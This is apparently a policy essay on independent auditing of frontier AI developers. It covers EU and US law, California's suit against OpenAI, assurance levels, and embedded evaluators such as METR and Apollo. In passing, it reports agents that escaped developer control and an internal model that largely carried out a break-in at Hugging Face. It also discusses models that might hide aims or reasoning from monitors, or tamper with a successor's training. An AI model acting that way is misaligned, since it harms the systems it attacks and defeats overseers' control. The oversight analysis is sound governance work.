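The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models and imposes extra duties if a model could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not require them to hire an annual compliance auditor, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires independent audits of very large online platforms.

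The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators look for dangers in a model, including ones the company may have missed, but they do not check whether the company's staff skipped a review or left a model off a list.

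The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can investigate both kinds of problem. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, including through access to its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without first suspecting a breach, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. These experts may run the same tests as evaluators hired by the company, but the company cannot narrow their assignment by contract.

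The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. A provider that refuses access, or supplies incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, which is large enough to deter some concealment even if detection is unlikely. How often the Commission will use these powers is uncertain. The IAEA hardly ever used its power to demand special inspections, and its officials regarded such a demand as confrontational. If the Commission uses its powers routinely, companies will have less reason to treat each request as an accusation.

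### A federal bill with licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of private scrutiny in the United States. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a cosponsor, describes an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer would count as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over three years.

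The verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding.

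Illinois's auditor can find that a developer kept a weak promise, but this verifier would have to report that the promise was too weak. That judgment would be difficult because the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to measure either with much confidence. Two competent verifiers could disagree about both. Access "at any time" would help verifiers find hidden violations, but the summary does not mention a duty to search for unregistered models.

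The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting, a clause its sponsors aimed at laws like Illinois's. If the bill passed in this form, the Illinois audits might never start. Illinois already lets a developer follow a designated federal standard on incident reporting instead of the state's rules, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as its own.

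### Contracts and subpoenas

When a developer refuses to share evidence, a private auditor can complain, report the refusal or resign, while a public authority can order the developer to hand the evidence over. California's investigation of OpenAI shows that this power can help, but also that it can work slowly.

At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to supply evidence. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. On 16 November the state sued. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and created a public nuisance. It also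 alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was filed.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing the news site CyberScoop, reports the state's claim that the company answered its subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says in Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) that the company had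 briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. He also said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published.

If the state's account is right, METR's investigators got much better evidence about the Hugging Face break-in by agreement than California got by subpoena. This may be because OpenAI had helped choose METR's questions and had a right to redact, whereas anything it gives the attorney general may be used in a case against it. But METR had agreed not to investigate whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, which the state's inquiry does cover.

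The lawsuit gives California another way to get the evidence. Before an American civil trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. Lawyers call this "discovery", which is unrelated to a discovery mandate. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the process could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account from the public.

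The possible fines are small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, though the court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices. Such an order could do more for safety than the fines, and could give future auditors clear duties to check.

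Compelled evidence is a poor replacement for regular audits because a prosecutor needs a suspected breach of the law, may lack the skill to interpret a model's behaviour, and usually gets involved after something has gone wrong. An auditor can work every year and examine dangers even when no law has been broken. However, Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A developer that heeds this warning may share less information with its auditor. A legal duty to cooperate, with a penalty for refusal, would make it harder to withhold information.

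### A model mandate clause

None of the texts above clearly combines a check of declared practices with permission to follow evidence elsewhere and a duty to report obstruction. A contract or a law could do so in a few sentences:

> The auditor must test whether the developer kept each commitment in Schedule 1 throughout 2026, and whether the records used for that test are complete. If the auditor has reason to suspect an undeclared breach or a serious danger, it may extend its work to any model, team or period without the developer's consent. The developer must supply, within ten working days, whatever the auditor reasonably requests. The auditor must list every refusal, delay or restriction that limited its work, both in its published report and in a notice to the regulator.

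The important phrases do the following work:

- "Kept each commitment" makes the auditor test what the company did. A developer could not pass merely because its controls operated as it intended.
- "In Schedule 1 throughout 2026" fixes the list and the period. The schedule should give the exact wording and dates of each commitment, and include legal duties such as incident reporting, which the Illinois audit may leave out.
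- "Whether the records used for that test are complete" obliges the auditor to compare the register with evidence from elsewhere, even when every sampled record looks perfect.
- "Reason to suspect" is a deliberately low standard. A specific tip or an unexplained model in the access logs would meet it. But a well-hidden violation may give no reason for suspicion, so the contract should also reserve some hours for searching without one.
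- "May extend" is a permission, and an auditor hoping for another contract might not use it. A stricter clause would say "shall" where the suspected danger is serious.
- "Without the developer's consent" would have mattered in Apollo Research's dispute with OpenAI, because Apollo could have widened the assessment itself instead of having to ask.
- "Reasonably requests" protects the developer from demands for irrelevant secrets. The two sides will sometimes disagree about what is reasonable, so they should name someone in advance who can decide within days.
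- "Every refusal, delay or restriction" asks for facts and not for a judgement of motive. The auditor can report that the logs arrived six weeks late without having to prove that anyone was hiding something.
- "A notice to the regulator" passes the problem to an authority that may be able to compel the evidence. Under a voluntary agreement with no regulator, the notice could go to the board's independent committee, which can give orders to managers but may not want to embarrass the company.

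## What auditors need to see

Even if a developer agrees to supply whatever an auditor reasonably requests, the auditor has to know what to request, which depends on the claim being audited. For example, if a company promises to review every model before its first practical use, an auditor who can only send prompts to the models might discover that one is dangerous, but couldn't find out when it was reviewed or whether staff were already using it.

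### Which evidence tests which claim

| Access | Claims it can test | What stays untestable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model queries | A model refuses dangerous requests, or lacks an ability that ordinary tests would reveal | Whether the company's own test results are right |
| Weights and internals | The tested and deployed files match; a model's good behaviour does not conceal a different aim (weak evidence only) | Whether a model that behaves well in conversation is hiding something |
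| Training data and logs | Training did not reward deception; staff tested the version they say they tested | Where a bad tendency came from, and whether training taught the model to hide it |
| Compute records | The company carried out no undeclared training run above a certain size | Whether the list of large models is complete |
| Governance records | The right person approved a launch, in time and with the test results at hand | Whether the company followed its own procedure |
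| Internal messages | The reasons on file for a decision were the real ones | What staff knew and worried about at the time |
| Staff interviews | A procedure works in practice as it does on paper | Anything that nobody wrote down |

When auditors query a model, it matters whether its safeguards are on. If the model refuses to help design a weapon, the auditor can't tell whether it is unable to help or its safeguards blocked the answer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without safeguards when the claim concerns the worst a model could do. Access to the weights lets auditors study a model's internal activity or train it further. In the auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, only the teams with the weights and training data found the model's hidden aim.

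Auditors also need early access. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do serious damage before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer. But the incident supports the argument, because a model that OpenAI was using only internally carried out most of the attack.

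Auditors can judge the quality of an argument well by reading documents, which is mostly how METR, in its May 2026 review, found the gap in Anthropic's evidence. But documents are weaker evidence that the facts in an argument are true, because the auditee wrote them. An auditor who could read only an approval form might accept its statement that a model passed all its tests, even though a chat from the day before shows the team agreeing to run half of them later.

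### Who chooses the evidence

Evidence is more informative when the auditor selects it. Suppose a developer's incident log has 200 entries, ten of them serious. If the auditor draws 40 at random, the chance of missing all ten serious entries is only about 10%. A company that chooses the 40 itself can leave out all ten, and outsiders cannot calculate how likely that is.

Most arrangements fall between a free search and a set of documents the company has prepared. In its first review of Anthropic, METR (2025) chose the questions, but Anthropic decided which documents to share and wrote the answers. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI selected the transcripts, though METR could assess the search rule that produced the final batch.

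Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every auditor could include such a list with almost no extra effort, and it would show readers what the company refused. But an auditor can request only what it knows or suspects exists. An employee with ordinary access to the company's systems may come across a strange model while looking for something else, and people often find undeclared things this way.

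Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count it against a company when it refuses access without adequate justification, which is called drawing an adverse inference. They cite the standards on how financial auditors should qualify their opinions. Those standards also allow a milder response, in which an auditor who can't get enough evidence declines to give an opinion and leaves open whether anything is wrong. Since a company may have an honest reason to refuse, Brundage and colleagues also want an outside body to settle disagreements.

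### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access auditors have at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Would miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; signed statements; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; brief red teaming; interviews with key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already in January 2026 |
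| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests; looking for concealed abilities; checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
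| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; safety-related messages; all relevant staff; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; following major decisions as managers make them | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
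| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; buildings and staff at short notice | Several independent teams; physical tests of chips; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements, but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3, the auditor's purpose changes to looking for concealment, and everything the company does is in scope unless the parties agree otherwise. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity still would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very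 high. They designed AAL-4 for that level of distrust, with agreements between rival governments such as the United States and China in mind.

The ten launches missing from the invented developer's register illustrate the difference. An AAL-2 auditor might find the six customer builds if the sample happened to include the partnerships team. An AAL-3 auditor, with access to every computer in the company, would have a good chance of finding the research group's three models as well. Even that auditor might miss the model that a manager deleted from the access logs. An AAL-4 auditor would see from the logs that someone had removed an entry.

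Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels might cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, so cost is probably a lesser obstacle for the largest developers than secrecy and a shortage of qualified people.

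The scale combines several things in one number, including how deeply the auditor looks, how much of the company the audit covers and how well the audit withstands deception. An audit can examine one training run in great depth and ignore the rest of the company. A single grade for such an audit would mislead readers by overstating its coverage or understating its depth.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

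Customer data, communications protected by attorney-client privilege, and details of model architecture are exceptions. Infobae reports that staff may not share these with METR, while CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* report that Anthropic may remove them from METR's publications. An evaluator who can read customers' conversations, even without being able to publish them, can check how a model behaves in real use instead of having to trust Anthropic's summaries.

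METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. Even under these terms, Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from METR's November assessment.

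METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic has been building since 2025. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

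The permission rule makes reports from the lowest tier harder to interpret. If Anthropic can block unfavourable reports, readers who see only favourable ones can't know whether others were withheld. Infobae reports that Anthropic lists freedom to publish among four conditions for evaluating frontier models, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. By that standard, work in the lowest tier may be useful to Anthropic's engineers but is not enough for the public.

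Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, he says, get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm works in the same business, but the Hugging Face investigation supports him, since three people there had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that made serious mistakes. Even if employee-like access lets evaluators look at anything, they can only review what they have time for. METR's reports would be easier to judge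 if they stated which parts of the company the team never reached.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published its own terms for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas to test and seven principles, including time for it to fix findings before publication. The agreements followed on 16 November.

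| | Task | People and time | Evidence | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their alignment or controls | Six people, four months | Relevant code and data; results of reinforcement learning, with reasoning and rewards; queries to unfinished versions | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
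| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Versions of the model from that run; training and test transcripts; monitoring records | Not stated | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Its own report, after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
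| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI is offering Apollo substantial evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can send prompts to versions of a model from different points in its training. Apollo could therefore look for when a bad tendency appears and compare it with what the model was being rewarded for. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider would struggle to tell which reason applied, since an embarrassing log may also contain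 trade secrets.

Two restrictions on Apollo's dealings with staff are more worrying together than separately. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An engineer who wants to report her own manager is unlikely to go ahead on those terms. Apollo also needs OpenAI's attestation, or its own proof, before publishing what staff say. This keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but if an approved researcher mentions an incident involving a model outside the agreed scope, Apollo may have no access to the logs that would confirm it. OpenAI would then decide whether the public hears any details.

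Apollo Research can also publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, a right it calls essential. Without that right, Apollo might not have been free to complain in December about the scope of the assessment.

METR's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest case of an auditor directing its own investigation within limits set by the company it audits. Under OpenAI's terms, which thezvi quotes, METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches, analyses and experiments to run, but only within one selected training run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still pending an agreement on scope.

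Transluce will look at models that only OpenAI's staff use but can't publish results about them, so readers will learn about the quality of the tests only from models already on the market. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take any dispute over access first to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. A follow-up of about eight weeks, with broader access, is planned for early 2027.

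### Employee-like access and its critics

In an October proposal for assessing unreleased models, METR had described the access it wanted. It proposed a broad survey of misalignment to understand the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was "less expansive" than the proposal.

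Critics compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni, another of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why there were negotiations at all, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

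OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and to have OpenAI confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI's announcement, which ITPro quotes, presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Thezvi finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord, which asks for much less.

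The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. An employee who couldn't read the company's messages or speak freely to colleagues would find it hard to do her job. The lack of standards might explain why the four agreements differ so much, but it doesn't explain why they fall short of the pledge, because Anthropic had announced much broader access for METR a month earlier.

Whether the gap matters depends on the mandate. Korbak's "specific job" is close to verification, and for some specific jobs OpenAI's terms may be good enough. To test whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs the training data, the rewards and the unfinished versions of the model far more than it needs Slack. But OpenAI also says the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", which is discovery. For that, assessors need to look in places the company did not think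 to offer. Slack is an obvious one, because staff often discuss odd behaviour there before anyone files an incident report.

### Placing the arrangements on the scale

The following placements are the author's own judgement, based on the published terms.

| Arrangement | Depth | Breadth | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | AAL-2 or slightly higher | AAL-2 | AAL-2, if the team uses its access across the company |
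| Apollo Research at OpenAI | AAL-2 | AAL-1 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| METR at OpenAI | AAL-2 for one training run | AAL-1 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence | AAL-1 | AAL-1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Possibly high | Unclear | Not rated, because the work is mainly advice |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic ranks highest because the team can talk to staff freely, use internal tools and examine the company's practices as well as its models. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic's terms protect details of model architecture, and because one team of six can't monitor all major training runs and decisions. The placement is based on what the terms allow, so METR would still have to do the work of an AAL-2 audit, such as rerunning some of Anthropic's tests and confirming that the tested models are the deployed ones.

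Apollo will spend four months examining evidence from deep inside the training process, but only for agreed claims and models. Transluce's engagement is the shortest of those with an announced length, and it covers selected tests and a handful of models. None of the arrangements reaches AAL-3, so even if every report is favourable, OpenAI or Anthropic could still be hiding something.

Given these events, Brundage and colleagues' timetable looks slightly optimistic for AAL-2 and very optimistic for higher levels. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. METR's reviews of Anthropic that spring relied heavily on documents and written answers, and did not report rerunning the company's tests. The access that AAL-2 needs seems to have arrived in October, a few months late and without standard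 methods. Anthropic announced it only 33 days after its chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, so unwillingness had probably been a bigger obstacle than technology.

That is less true of AAL-3, for which January's estimate was "possibly early 2027". It requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect the audit, and cryptographic records of how the company used its computers. FlashProve, the prototype for proving which model produced a reply, covers finished models but not training. AAL-4 also needs trustworthy checks on the chips. Brundage and colleagues made both estimates conditional on significant investment starting soon, and nothing in the autumn agreements suggests either level is close.

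### Protecting secrets without hiding evidence

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any of its safeguards, so each outsider with access to the weights adds to the danger the audit is supposed to reduce. Auditors such as METR work for several rival developers, and those developers might learn one another's methods through the auditor. Privacy law protects some customer data, and export controls may prevent a company from showing certain files to foreign nationals.

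Several methods can reduce these risks, but each one leaves the auditor having to trust something else.

| Remedy | What it protects | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reading room or company laptop | Files, against copying and theft | That the company's system shows everything and that managers don't use what they see of the searches |
| Restricted team | Trade secrets, by limiting who learns them | The few colleagues who saw the evidence |
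| Query that the developer runs under observation | Customer data and the rest of the database | That the database is complete and genuine |
| Secure enclave | The model's weights and the auditor's test questions | The chip, its software, and the company's choice of model |
| Cryptographic proof of a model's output | The weights | That the proven model is the one the reviewers tested, and that no other models are in use |

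#### Reading rooms and restricted teams

In a reading room, auditors work at the company's office on computers that don't let them copy or send files. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, and METR's staff at Anthropic use company hardware. This prevents large leaks, though people can still remember what they have read. It also makes hidden violations harder to find, because a company that controls the computers can usually see what the auditors search for. A manager who notices them searching for "unregistered model" has time to prepare an explanation. The contract should therefore bar anyone under audit from seeing the search history. A small security team could keep the logs, and the auditor could check who had opened them.

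A restricted team works like the "clean teams" that companies use before a merger, in which a few people see a rival's secrets but stay out of any decision where those secrets would give an advantage. Two auditors might read the details of a model's architecture and tell their colleagues only whether the model could hide its reasoning from the monitors, but the colleagues then can't check that judgement. If the company splits the whole audit among such teams, nobody may see enough to notice that two harmless-looking facts combine into a serious problem. The lead auditor should be able to ask any team a follow-up question, even without access to its files.

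#### Queries under observation

Sometimes an auditor needs only a number, such as how many customer conversations triggered a safety alert that nobody reviewed. The auditor can write the query, watch a company engineer run it, and receive the total without reading any conversations. If the total is one or two, the company may have to withhold further details to avoid identifying a customer.

The auditor learns little from watching the engineer if the database is missing relevant records. The auditor can test for this beforehand by creating conversations through ordinary customer accounts, using prompts that should set off the alarm, and checking that the query counts them. This would show whether the database omits whole groups of customers, but probably not whether somebody has deleted a few particular conversations.

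Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for auditors to read. The auditor would then have to trust the AI system as well, which is hard to justify if the developer under audit built it.

#### Enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions, and neither sees what the other loaded. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work on a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which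 the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments.

An auditor can't use an enclave to verify that the developer loaded the right model. Proofs like FlashProve's could help by showing that the test results and the replies customers receive came from the same weights, without revealing those weights. But they would not show whether staff were using a more dangerous, untested model.

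#### Applying the remedies to internal messages

OpenAI's Slack messages may include trade secrets, customers' names, legal advice and gossip, so the company has a reasonable case against letting outsiders copy all of them, but a much weaker case for refusing all access. Outside lawyers could first remove the legal advice. Two approved auditors could then search the remaining messages in a reading room, using terms they don't share with managers, and take away only the passages that bear on a safety commitment. OpenAI would still have to trust the auditors to be discreet. The auditors would have to trust that the lawyers removed only legal advice, though they could ask their own lawyer to check a random sample of what was removed.

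## Keeping auditors independent and findings public

An auditor with access to every log can still soften her findings because the developer chose her, pays her, might hire her again or can block publication.

A developer that chooses its own auditor will tend to pick a lenient one. Even competent, sincere auditors disagree about borderline evidence, such as an undated approval, and a developer can see from their past reports which ones give companies the benefit of the doubt. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which select their own reviewers.

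An auditor paid by her client has a reason to keep the client happy, and a stronger one if she hopes to be rehired. If an audit earns $1 million a year and clients usually stay for five years, a harsh first report puts another $4 million at risk. She can protect that income without lying, by accepting a manager's explanation and not asking for the email that would prove it, or by describing a breach as a record-keeping error.

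A developer that controls publication can mislead readers even if every auditor is strict. Suppose a developer has broken a promise, and any one audit has a 30% chance of missing the breach. If the developer commissions three independent audits and publishes only the most favourable, it has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting a clean report to show. Medical researchers had a similar problem with unpublished drug trials, and many journals now require them to register a trial before it starts. If developers announced each audit in advance, with its questions and due date, readers would notice when a report never appeared.

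CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, but the information needed to explain a danger is often a trade secret.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat. Some polluting factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 factories at random. In the control group, 240 factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

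- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the work.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if they were inventing plausible numbers.

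Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Better auditors can't explain the whole difference, because auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly when the factory did not choose or pay them. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is modest compared with the usual differences between factories, but the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

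The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them once it received accurate reports. Honest audits of AI developers may have less effect if nobody acts on the findings.

#### What could carry over to AI

Central payment should be the easiest measure to apply to AI, because one body can pay auditors however few there are. Repeat checks may work better for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from the repeat check, but a saved model version stays the same. A second team could rerun a random tenth of the auditor's tests on that version. It could not repeat a search for hidden violations as exactly, but it could use planted violations to measure how well the auditor searched.

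Random assignment is harder with perhaps six developers and three qualified auditors. An auditor might already work for a rival or lack the right expertise, and drawing a new one every year would waste the months spent learning how a company works. It would be better to choose an auditor by lot for a three-year term that the developer can't renew. The developer could object to an auditor only by documenting a conflict of interest.

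Even then, each auditor would expect to deal with the same developers again. The auditors would also check one another's work, so each might go easy on a colleague who could check theirs next year. A public body with its own technical staff could do the repeat checks instead.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the least promising part of the Gujarat scheme to apply to AI auditing. The Gujarat auditors took many readings that others could repeat. An AI auditor might produce only one large report a year, and a bonus based on two or three disputed judgements would mostly reward luck.

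### Who should pay

When the auditee pays, audits can begin without a law or a donor to fund them, and the companies with the most complicated systems bear the cost of auditing them. The Gujarat results are a strong argument against letting the same company also choose the auditor. If the company must pay, an independent committee of its board should appoint the auditor, agree the whole fee in advance and bar the auditor from other paid work for the company. This stops the managers under audit from controlling the auditor's appointment and pay, but the directors may also prefer an audit that finds few problems.

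Donations can free auditors from relying on fees from the developers they audit. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments. However, it discloses on its website that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. On an earlier version of the site, METR also disclosed using computing credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the Hugging Face investigation alone, it used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI.

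Model access may matter more to METR than money would, because it can't study unreleased models without the developers' cooperation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but its embedded team works on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices. It has still published unwelcome findings, including its May conclusion that Anthropic's report had not adequately supported its own claim. These findings count against the idea that METR stays silent to keep its access, although outsiders can't know what criticism, if any, it withheld.

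Donors have interests too. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may prefer a reassuring report, while an auditor whose donors fear AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming one. Donations also can't guarantee that every developer gets an audit every year.

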